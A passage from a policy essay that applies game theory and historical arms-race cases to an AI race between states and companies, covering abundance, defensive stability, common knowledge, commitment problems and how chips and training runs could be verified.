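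The bargain can survive a longer delay in detecting cheating when the hazard is higher. In the earlier example, where the hazard is 0.9, a company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for longer than a company at full speed would need to multiply its profit by about 3.4 while its rival stood still. If the hazard is 0.6, that threshold falls to the time needed for a 19% rise in profit. If the hazard is 1 or more, a company doesn't gain from cheating however long it hides it.

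Knowing the danger can therefore partly make up for not knowing how far along a rival is. Companies that rightly believe they are in great danger can hold back even if they see each other's work late, but companies in moderate danger need to see it almost at once to do the same. With Claude Mythos Preview, the delay before public release was at least two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

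More visibility doesn't always help, even here. In their July model, where a company that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company doubts whether its rival would ever stop. The companies might stop together on an expected date, or one might stop first and trust the other to follow when it finds out. Faster news makes it safer to stop first. But it also means a company loses less by racing past the expected date until it can confirm that its rival has stopped, and if both companies wait for confirmation, neither stops.

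In one of their examples, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, a race would lead to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together can work if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, and stopping first can work if it takes less than about seven months. If the delay is between those two lengths, the companies race until disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end restraint that had worked before, although a large enough improvement would restore the restraint.

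### Whether uncertainty keeps the peace

In the models, rivals either have knowledge or lack it. States in a real race would be uncertain about nearly everything, and writers on AI disagree about whether that uncertainty makes them safer.

Drexler thinks that much of this uncertainty will last and that it favours cooperation, because a state that can't be confident of winning has a reason to prefer an arrangement that doesn't depend on winning. He also thinks that ending the uncertainty could be dangerous. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he imagines a state that comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing. It might see defeat as a threat to its existence and turn to nuclear weapons. It could, for instance, explode one high above the sea off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds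 of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that its rival would retaliate only in kind.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because progress happens in data, code and private computers, where there are no missiles to count. She concludes that reaching AGI sooner may be more stable, if rivals can watch each other's progress on the way. AGI could then help leaders predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade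 or sanctions, and so avoid wars that neither side wants.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes the opposite case in the next chapter of the collection. He thinks the speed of the competition is itself the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners. Two years earlier, he writes, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had between a few days and a few weeks to test one. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. This is close to what happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company that learns a rival has dropped a precaution has a reason to drop it too, and its own policy may allow it to.

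Brundage's argument is stronger. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies will be able to see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Most of the benefits she expects come from that openness rather than from speed. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely, and the secrecy around unreleased models in 2026 suggests that it might. Kreps also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as many forecasters now believe, racing would shorten the ambiguous period only a little and would still leave less time for safety.

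These objections do not refute her worry about miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, share it, and add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Drexler gives the real example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when the United States discovered it in 2023. He accepts that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that soldiers, spies, scientists and politicians in a single government may disagree about what is uncertain.

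Drexler and Kreps mostly discuss different kinds of uncertainty. Drexler's best argument concerns uncertainty about whether effort will bring victory. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this is low decisiveness, and it nearly always makes states more careful. Kreps mostly discusses uncertainty about what a rival has built and what it plans to do, which can make a state more careful or more reckless. A government could try to reduce the second kind of uncertainty while keeping the first. Drexler proposes roughly this when he recommends showing rivals the limits of particular weapons while the outcome of a war stays unpredictable.

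Doubt about victory restrains only leaders who feel it, however, and most of Europe's leaders in 1914 expected a short war.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice learned, in the middle of building a dangerous weapon, that the rival it feared was far behind.

The United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about German progress is partly why the government put development ahead of safety. They quote Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to President Roosevelt had helped start the work. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted him as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

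By the end of 1944, Allied investigators following the armies through Europe had found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Manhattan Project carried on and tested its first bomb that July. Einstein's regret shows that accurate information might have changed his mind in 1939, but he had no power to stop the project in 1944. By then the United States had spent heavily on the bomb and was still at war with Japan, which gave it a new reason to finish.

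The missile race is a better test, because the rival still existed after the fear proved false. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. In 1961, with the help of photographs from spy satellites, American intelligence found that the United States was ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

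Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how secrecy can lead a state to race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. This explanation fits the years up to 1961 well. But they also report that the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built about 96% of that force after it learned it was ten times ahead. In their model, a state that discovers such a lead should compete less.

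There are several possible reasons why it did not. The government had ordered some of the missiles before 1961, and cancelling them would have been expensive and unpopular. Satellites could count the missiles the Soviet Union had, but not the ones it would have in 1965. Officials may also have wanted a large lead to deter Soviet moves elsewhere. The better count did not prevent crises either. The most dangerous one, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, came a year later.

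News that a rival was ahead had a much faster effect. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, and his government had underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the programme a priority again. An American test failed that December, but the United States had a satellite in orbit by the end of January.

The paper's examples of restraint are weaker. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues take as a sign that secrecy can keep closely matched rivals from racing. But the hostile powers they mention are the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no need to race South Africa. Argentina and Brazil chose not to build bombs when they could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were. That fits the model better,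 but it is a case of states giving up a race they could not win, and doesn't show that leaders slow down because they are ahead.

These are only a few cases, and all of them involve weapons that governments wanted for more than one reason. They still suggest that news of a rival's progress speeds up a state that is behind more reliably than it slows down one that is ahead. If the same is true of AI, proof that China was nine months behind would not by itself persuade Washington to pause, because American companies would still be racing each other and officials would still see uses for a larger lead.

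## Whether abundance and better defences make winning worth less

Drexler argues that advanced AI makes winning the AI race less valuable than it looks. The technology could create so much wealth that a fair share would be nearly as good as the whole, and make defences so strong that a state could be safe from its rivals without dominating them.

### What a fair share is worth

In his 2018 talk, Drexler imagines two parties that each hold half of all resources. He measures the value of their holdings by the logarithm, a common way to express that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. On this measure, every doubling is worth the same, whether it starts from $100,000 or $100 million.

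If total resources grow by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other has less than a third of what it started with. If they grow a thousandfold, the party left with 10% is still 200 times as rich as before. Natural logarithms give these gains:

| Total grows to | Equal split | Taking 90% | Left with 10% | Chance of failure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
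| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

The last column assumes that if a party tries to take 90% and fails, it ends up with only what it had at the start. With thousandfold growth, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is at least about 92%.

This would greatly lower the threshold for racing, meaning the highest risk of catastrophe at which racing is still worthwhile. In the LessWrong model, that threshold was 10% if a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good and a mutual pause was worth nothing. If both sides paused and later split a thousandfold expansion equally, each would get about 91% of the value of taking everything, and the threshold would drop to 0.9%.

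The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* supports the same conclusion. If a loser gets 5.30 and a winner 7.50, the winner's advantage is about 0.3. By the paper's formulas, a state should then pause if its rival pauses, even if a catastrophe would only cancel everyone's gains. If its rival races, the state should still pause once a catastrophe is about 1.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 8.9 times when the loser gets nothing. But the loser has no way to make the winner hand over the 10%.

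Growth deters a grab only because a failed grab forfeits the growth. Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 to a party's gain however much resources grow. If a party that failed still received 10% of the total, it could accept a 27% chance of failure at any rate of growth. Drexler expects conflict over the spoils to be very destructive, and a war between nuclear powers would be, but a failed attempt to corner the market in robots might be much less destructive.

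The parties would also have to agree on what share is fair. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that shares in a compromise follow each side's chance of winning a fight for everything, so a leader with an 80% chance might not settle for half. There is still plenty of room for a deal if both sides' values are logarithmic. If the winner of a fight would get 90% and the loser 10%, and fighting wasted no resources, the leader would prefer any share above 58% to a fight, and the follower any share above 16%.

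### How much more a government would want

These results change greatly if values are not logarithmic. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that after superintelligence many groups, having already satisfied their other wants, might value resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good. A government that hoped to spread its ideology across the galaxy might think this way. After thousandfold growth, it should try to take 90% unless the chance of failure is above 44%, and further growth barely changes that figure. If instead each doubling were worth half as much as the one before, a chance of failure of about one in 2,250 would be enough to deter it.

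Drexler acknowledges in his 2024 essay that the logarithm is imperfect, since most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. This favours his conclusion, but he adds that his argument only holds if leaders face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold expansion can also be treated as 17 successive expansions of 50%. A leader who decides on them one at a time, and thinks a failed grab would lose them only the current one, faces the choice in the first row of the table every time.

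Linear values don't rule out cooperation. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes hypothetical people who would each like to fill the universe with simulations of themselves, but also care a thousandth as much about something that everyone values. If a million of them pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good and ends up a thousand times better off. But the benefit depends on the number of contributors. Two equal powers that pooled their resources would each get only twice as much, so they would gain only if they valued the shared good more than half as much as their private aims.

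### Rank and relative gains

Some goods stay scarce however rich the world becomes. For example, only one country can be the most powerful. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that contests over status become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs, so rich societies may be less peaceful than many people assume.

Drexler replies that growth can make everyone richer without changing their ranking. In an example from his talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not two governments that both want to be first. Suppose a government values each doubling of its lead over its rival as much as each doubling of its own wealth, and that a failed attempt to get ahead would leave both sides as they started. After thousandfold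 growth, it would accept a 29% chance of failure to take 90% of the wealth, compared with 8% if it valued only its own wealth. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

States may also care about rank for the sake of safety. Realists in international relations hold that states worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their rivals, while their critics think states care mainly about absolute gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. This supports Drexler's argument, because it suggests that governments could stop worrying about a rival's wealth if the rival could not use it against them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he makes the same distinction between having vast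 resources and using them against someone.

AI could make the distinction harder to maintain by turning small leads into large ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. At that rate, a country one year ahead of another has an economy about 2% larger. If economies doubled every year, the leader's would be twice as large, and if they doubled every month, about 4,000 times as large. In its summary, Forethought concludes that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, though only if it tried hard to. A rival left with 1% after thousandfold growth would be 20 times as rich as it is now, but the leader would have 99 times its resources.

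Drexler says defences could keep such a rival safe, but his 2024 essay leaves the explanation for later. Fearon is more concrete in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He thinks nuclear weapons turned intense conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer state can outbid a richer one if it cares more about the outcome. Relative wealth would then matter less than realists fear, at least to a state with a secure nuclear force.

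### Drexler's payoff table

*Coercive Cooperation* puts numbers on the choice between security and domination:

| | B seeks mutual security | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks mutual security** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks stand for a continued race, which either side might win. Drexler counts states that arm only to deter an attack as seeking domination, because he thinks nobody can tell the two kinds of state apart when so much is uncertain. He says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose the first cell, but that states wrongly dismiss it as technically infeasible.

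Correcting that mistake would not be enough, because these payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival that seeks only security, a state should still seek domination, because domination is worth 100 and security 95. It should also seek domination against a rival that does the same, unless a continued race is as bad as certain defeat.

It takes very little to turn it into a stag hunt. The 100 assumes that a state that tries to dominate a peaceful rival always succeeds. If it succeeded less than 97.5% of the time and suffered defeat otherwise, the attempt would be worth less than 95. Suppose also that a continued race is worth 0 on average and that whatever one side gains from an attempt the other loses. Before choosing security, a state would then need this much confidence that its rival will do the same:

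| Chance that an attempt at domination succeeds | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 0% |

Abundance alone isn't enough. Even if a fair share were worth the full 100, a state whose rival was certain to succeed would need complete trust to cooperate. Defences lower the chance of success, so they have far more effect on how much trust cooperation requires.

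Drexler's numbers reflect material welfare, and he admits in a footnote that they may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of regaining sacred territory. If victory for its own sake were worth another 50 to a leader, he would try to dominate a peaceful rival whenever his chance of success was above 78%. Drexler replies that each side can enjoy thwarting the other's supposed plan for world domination. A leader might be able to present that as a triumph at home, but it would do little to satisfy one who wants a particular piece of land.

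### Defences that cannot attack

Drexler expects advanced AI to design weapons with precise limits and factories to produce them in enormous numbers. An interceptor, for example, might have too short a range to reach the other side's territory. Each state could check the limits on the other's weapons through structured transparency, which reveals the facts needed for the check and keeps other secrets hidden. Drexler says this would move rivals from the most dangerous of Jervis's situations, where attack is easier than defence and offensive and defensive forces look alike, to the safest.

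Drexler argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that defence could hold even if attack remains easier, because countries can deploy much more defence than attack. He says people who ask which technology has the advantage tacitly assume about equal amounts of each. Suppose it takes ten defending drones to stop one attacking drone. If each country spends half its budget on each kind, attacks get through. If both spend 99% on defence, each has 99 defenders for every attacker, and a country that cheated would have to build about ten times its permitted attack force to break through.

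This answer works well for a world that already has an agreement, but the ratio becomes lopsided only after rivals agree to limit their attack forces. Drexler adds that enough defences, together with verification, could prevent anyone from deploying new offensive systems. That would only help to preserve an agreement that rivals had already reached.

Fearon partly supports Drexler on conventional war. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous. If both sides could also hack each other's military systems, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, which might make both more hesitant to attack. He warns that if only one side could hack the other, the effect could be the opposite.

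Fearon and Drexler both doubt that one great power could safely conquer another, but for nearly opposite reasons. Fearon expects cities to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack, and notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Drexler hopes for defences that would make such weapons pointless. If those defences worked, they would remove the mutual vulnerability that Fearon thinks prevents conquest, so it would be very dangerous for one side to have them first.

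Defences can therefore look like preparation for an attack. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and its rival builds a shield that stops nine out of ten. If the country fires first, 30 missiles get through. If the rival first destroys 270 of them on the ground, the country can fire only 30 in reply, and three get through. A shield is most valuable to a state that strikes first, even if it built the shield only for protection. This worry shaped arguments about missile defence during the Cold War. To address it, Drexler proposes that both sides deploy defences together and verify each step.

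Checking may be harder than he expects. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND collection that civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors would need to see a state's military and economic secrets. Flexible factories add to the difficulty, because a country that can quickly produce a million interceptors may also be able to switch to producing a million attack drones. Inspectors could confirm that every existing weapon was defensive and still not know what the factories would make next month.

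States also want offensive weapons for reasons other than fear of invasion. In the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms help a state get its way in disputes as well as deter attacks. The expense of arming for deterrence also makes peace less valuable to a state, which leads to further arming even when both sides are certain of each other's aims. A government that accepted defensive stability would have to give up leverage as well as plans for conquest. Drexler's offer of wealth might compensate it for the lost leverage, but he does not say how much wealth that would take.

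Strong defences might also make a war worse if one broke out anyway. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that a greater offensive advantage tends to make wars shorter, more decisive and less costly. The trench warfare of the First World War is an example of the long, indecisive and costly fighting that can occur when defence has the advantage.

### The late pivot

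Drexler does not expect governments to stop racing soon, and he thinks it would be unrealistic to propose it. He recommends preparing for a "late pivot", in which they compete for now and switch to mutual defence when the risks become obvious. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that the technologies they need will arrive in roughly this order:

1. **Provably secure software**, because AI is already advancing quickly in programming and in proving theorems.
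2. **Structured transparency**, which depends on software that both sides can trust.
3. **Enormous productive capacity**, because manufacturing is harder to develop than software or sensors.
4. **Rapid design and deployment of new systems**, which requires that productive capacity.
5. **Overwhelming deployment of defences that others can verify**, which depends on everything before it.

He thinks faster progress could compress the sequence without changing the order, because each stage depends on earlier ones.

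In the first stage of the pivot, analysts in rival countries study defensive strategies and hold unofficial talks while their governments keep competing. Growing uncertainty then forces leaders to reconsider, and they adopt plans the analysts have prepared. The governments verify each other's steps to build confidence, and they shift their forces towards defence. Eventually, defences are strong enough that the countries' remaining disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival. Drexler thinks the military shift might take years, or perhaps only months. Arms makers and intelligence agencies would keep their budgets, because much of what they had built for the race would also help with defence.

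This is more politically realistic than asking those institutions to disband, but it leaves a dangerous gap. Once countries can produce new systems quickly and in huge numbers, they can mass-produce offensive weapons before overwhelming defences exist. A country that reaches this capacity a few months early has its best chance of winning just when Drexler wants it to stop competing. He would reply, as he does about the race in general, that no country can be confident of such a lead. His rule of thumb is that "if a strategy calls for subjugating a nuclear superpower, consider less risky alternatives".

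The most hopeful part of the sequence is that trustworthy means of checking come before mass production, so rivals could start to verify each other's factories before those factories could transform the military balance. To use this chance, governments would have to begin their pivot earlier than "late" suggests.

### Whether the abundance comes in time

Drexler gives about 3.5% a year as the usual rate of world economic growth. At that rate, output would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. If output doubled every year, it would take ten years. The first row of the table applies to a leader who expects only 50% growth before leaving office, and for that leader a grab can be worthwhile despite a 59% chance of failure.

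Forecasters disagree about how quickly physical abundance would follow once AI automates AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that within a year or two of that point, AI would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Epoch AI thinks debates about such forecasts should pay more attention to what it would take to build these technologies. If the necessary factories, mines and power stations take decades to build, rivals will make their most dangerous choices while they are still competing for shares of an economy much like today's.

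Drexler replies that the prospect of abundance can change incentives before the wealth exists, provided that leaders understand it in advance. This is reasonable, since investors and governments often act on expected gains. But leaders would have to believe in a very unusual future and expect rivals to honour the division of wealth when it arrives. They would also have to care about benefits that may come after they leave power, while a military lead offers gains much sooner.

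The payoff table also has no entry for loss of control. Drexler treats this danger as a design problem because he thinks developers can steer even superintelligent systems by giving them limited tasks and having other systems compete with and monitor them. For anyone less confident, abundance makes sharing more attractive than winning alone, but it also means that waiting delays a larger benefit. Two governments that trusted each other completely and wanted the thousandfold expansion might rush towards it together.

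## Why both sides must know, and be able to check

A government convinced that racing is too dangerous may still be better off racing if it expects its rival to race. In a stag hunt, pausing is the best move only if the rival is likely enough to pause too.

### How sure each side has to be

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls assurance the hard part of an agreement but does not calculate how much each side needs. The calculations below work this out from the essay's payoffs, in which losing is as bad as winning is good.

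Racing instead of pausing improves a side's prospects by (1 − *q*)*V*, whatever its rival does. Against a rival that pauses, racing turns a draw into a win. Against a rival that races, it turns certain defeat into an even contest. Racing also adds a danger worth *qD*, but only if the rival would have paused, since otherwise somebody is already running that risk. So a side that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* should pause if *p* × *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*. The confidence it needs is therefore

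(1 − *q*)*V* / (*qD*)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives these values:

| Probability of losing control (*q*) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 100% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

At an estimate of 5%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so no amount of confidence that the other side will cooperate is enough. Just above 10% it becomes a stag hunt, but each side has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. A government that raises its estimate from 15% to 30% was already in a stag hunt, but it now needs less trust. The worse defeat is, the more trust it needs. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required would rise to 77% at an estimate of 15%, and to 41% at an estimate of 30%.

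### When only one side is convinced

Suppose the American government puts *q* at 30% and the Chinese government puts it at 5%. (The names could be swapped.) With *V* at 1 and *D* at 9, China is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever the United States does.

The United States can work this out. If its rival is sure to race, it expects a payoff of −2.70 from racing and −3.40 from pausing, so it races too. It does so despite believing there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, just as it would if it believed the chance was 5%.

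China also prefers a mutual pause, which it values at 0, to a mutual race, which it values at −0.45. It would therefore sign an agreement, but break it if it could do so unseen. If the United States could detect a breach at once and start racing before China gained a lead, China could no longer race alone. It would have to choose between a mutual pause and a mutual race, and it would pause. In this model, fast and reliable checking can therefore substitute for persuasion, because even a rival that takes the danger much less seriously can keep an agreement if it expects to be caught in time.

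### Knowing that the other side knows

Now suppose both governments put *q* at 30%. To pause, each needs to be only 26% sure that the other will pause too. But each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other still puts *q* at 5% and will race. Each can therefore be at most 20% sure that the other will pause, so both race.

Suppose next that each government's spies discover the other's real estimate, but neither government knows that the other's spies have succeeded. The United States now knows that China's estimate is 30%. But it thinks China is still 80% sure that the American estimate is 5%, so it expects China to race, and races too. China reasons the same way. Both governments understand the danger, and each knows that the other does, but they still race.

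To escape, the two governments need common knowledge, which secret intelligence can't create. A test they watch together, or a finding their scientists publish jointly, comes much closer because each side sees the other learn the result.

A public promise is weaker evidence. A government that puts the risk at 30% and has decided to race anyway still does better if its rival pauses (a payoff of −2.00 instead of −2.70), so it has a reason to promise a pause it does not intend to make. A government that puts the risk at 5% has the same reason to claim to be frightened.

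In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon called it "farfetched" that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only difficulty, as in a pure stag hunt, since they could simply talk. This is a fair point when both sides know all the payoffs. It is weaker when each side has to guess whether it is in a stag hunt, and when a rival would say the same things either way.

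The RAND game theorists Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this among its limitations. But in their policy advice, they say that aligned incentives will lead to cooperation only if the United States and China have robust ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. In every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. In the repeated versions, the threat of retaliation deters a country only if its rival can detect a violation.

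### A ban without inspectors

Abraham and colleagues mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for restraint based on a shared danger. The convention shows what can happen when states agree about a danger but can't check on each other.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention banning their development, production and stockpiling opened for signature in 1972. It included no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention, helped to administer it, and soon began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

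In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

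The Soviet leadership knew these diseases were dangerous to everyone, including its own citizens. It cheated because it saw a military advantage and expected to get away with it. Suspicion of the Americans also played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

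The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a state with vaccines might hope to use a disease only against its enemies, while an AI system that escapes control harms its maker too. A government that put *q* at 50% would have much less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did. At 15%, it might still be tempted if it doubted that its rival was complying.

### Promises that expire

Even perfect inspection shows only that a rival is keeping an agreement now. Fearon's 1995 paper explains why that may not be enough. He asks why rational states ever go to war, since war is destructive and both sides could avoid the damage by agreeing in advance on the likely result. One of his two main answers is that states have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about them. The other is that states face commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer an agreement to war, but at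 least one would later have a reason to break it.

In a simple example, two states share something worth 1 a year. They value each year 10% less than the one before, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. Today each has a 50% chance of winning a war. Next year one of them will become stronger, and its chance will rise permanently to 80%. A war would inflict losses worth 0.5 on the weakening state.

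If the weakening state fights now, it can expect 5 − 0.5, or 4.5. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only what it could get by fighting next year, which is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. That is worth 1.35 today. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, waiting is worth only 2.35 in total, so the weakening state attacks. The rising state would promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

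*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The risk depends most on the size of the shift in power. If superintelligence raised a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, the weakening state in the example would get up to 4.6 by waiting, and peace would hold.

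A pause creates a commitment problem because the more it achieves, the more tempting it is to leave. Its purpose is to give safety research time to lower *q*. But as *q* falls from 30% to 15%, the confidence each side needs rises from 26% to 63%, and once *q* is below 10% the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both sides can foresee this, so each has a reason to prepare for the day when racing becomes safe enough. An agreement would therefore have to settle in advance who builds the safe system and how the two sides share what it produces, and it would need inspectors most at the end.

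Fearon's commitment problems are a serious difficulty for the idea that understanding brings cooperation, because the states in them already understand each other's motives perfectly. More knowledge can't help them. They need arrangements that keep either side from gaining a large advantage, such as small steps taken together, or defences that still work against a stronger rival.

### What an inspection gives away

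If fast checking can replace trust, it is puzzling that states so rarely agree to it. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. In the paper's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

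Real inspections reveal more than whether a side is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates are and how well it is defended. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the deal. Sometimes any access sufficient to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

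Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of land and air forces, but Britain feared they would expose its weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without help. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons each could watch from outside.

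Iraq is their most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them later. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

AI makes both requirements hard to meet. Inspectors would have to look closely, because civilian and military AI are so alike, but a visitor could then copy the model weights, the most valuable secret in the building. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the best open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A rival planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could also use a full list of data centres to choose targets.

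The conflict does not always prevent an agreement. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, which they could not steal just by looking.

### What inspectors could check now

The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and has checks that catch cheating 70% of the time. If the checks find nothing, its confidence that the rival is honest rises from 50% to 77%, which is enough to pause at a *q* of 15%. At a *q* of 30%, the same result would be enough for a government that began by giving its rival a one in ten chance of being honest. These figures assume that the rival can't find out which cheating the checks would miss.

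**Chips** are the easiest part of AI to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track nearly all new AI chips from the factory onwards, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the necessary memory, and one makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres with existing methods. If monitoring failed, they could cut the power and confirm that it stayed off.

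Undeclared data centres are the weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Larger hidden sites are easier for satellites to find because they need more cooling equipment. The table measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

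| Size of site, in H100s | What a satellite would see | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too large for the building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

The last column assumes that each chip works at 40% of its top speed. Four proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the lowest limit in three days but take eight years to exceed the highest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately disguised site, even one of that size. They add that their figure for what satellites can find is based on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

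It is harder to verify that known chips are not being used for **large training runs** than to verify that the chips exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that verifying training runs "appears difficult", partly because developers are learning to spread one run over many small sites. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not exchange the large amounts needed to train a model together.

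**Algorithmic progress** leaves almost no physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that developers worked out about half of the models' new methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known technique could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work on a few chips fail at full scale, so a secret project would eventually need a larger site.

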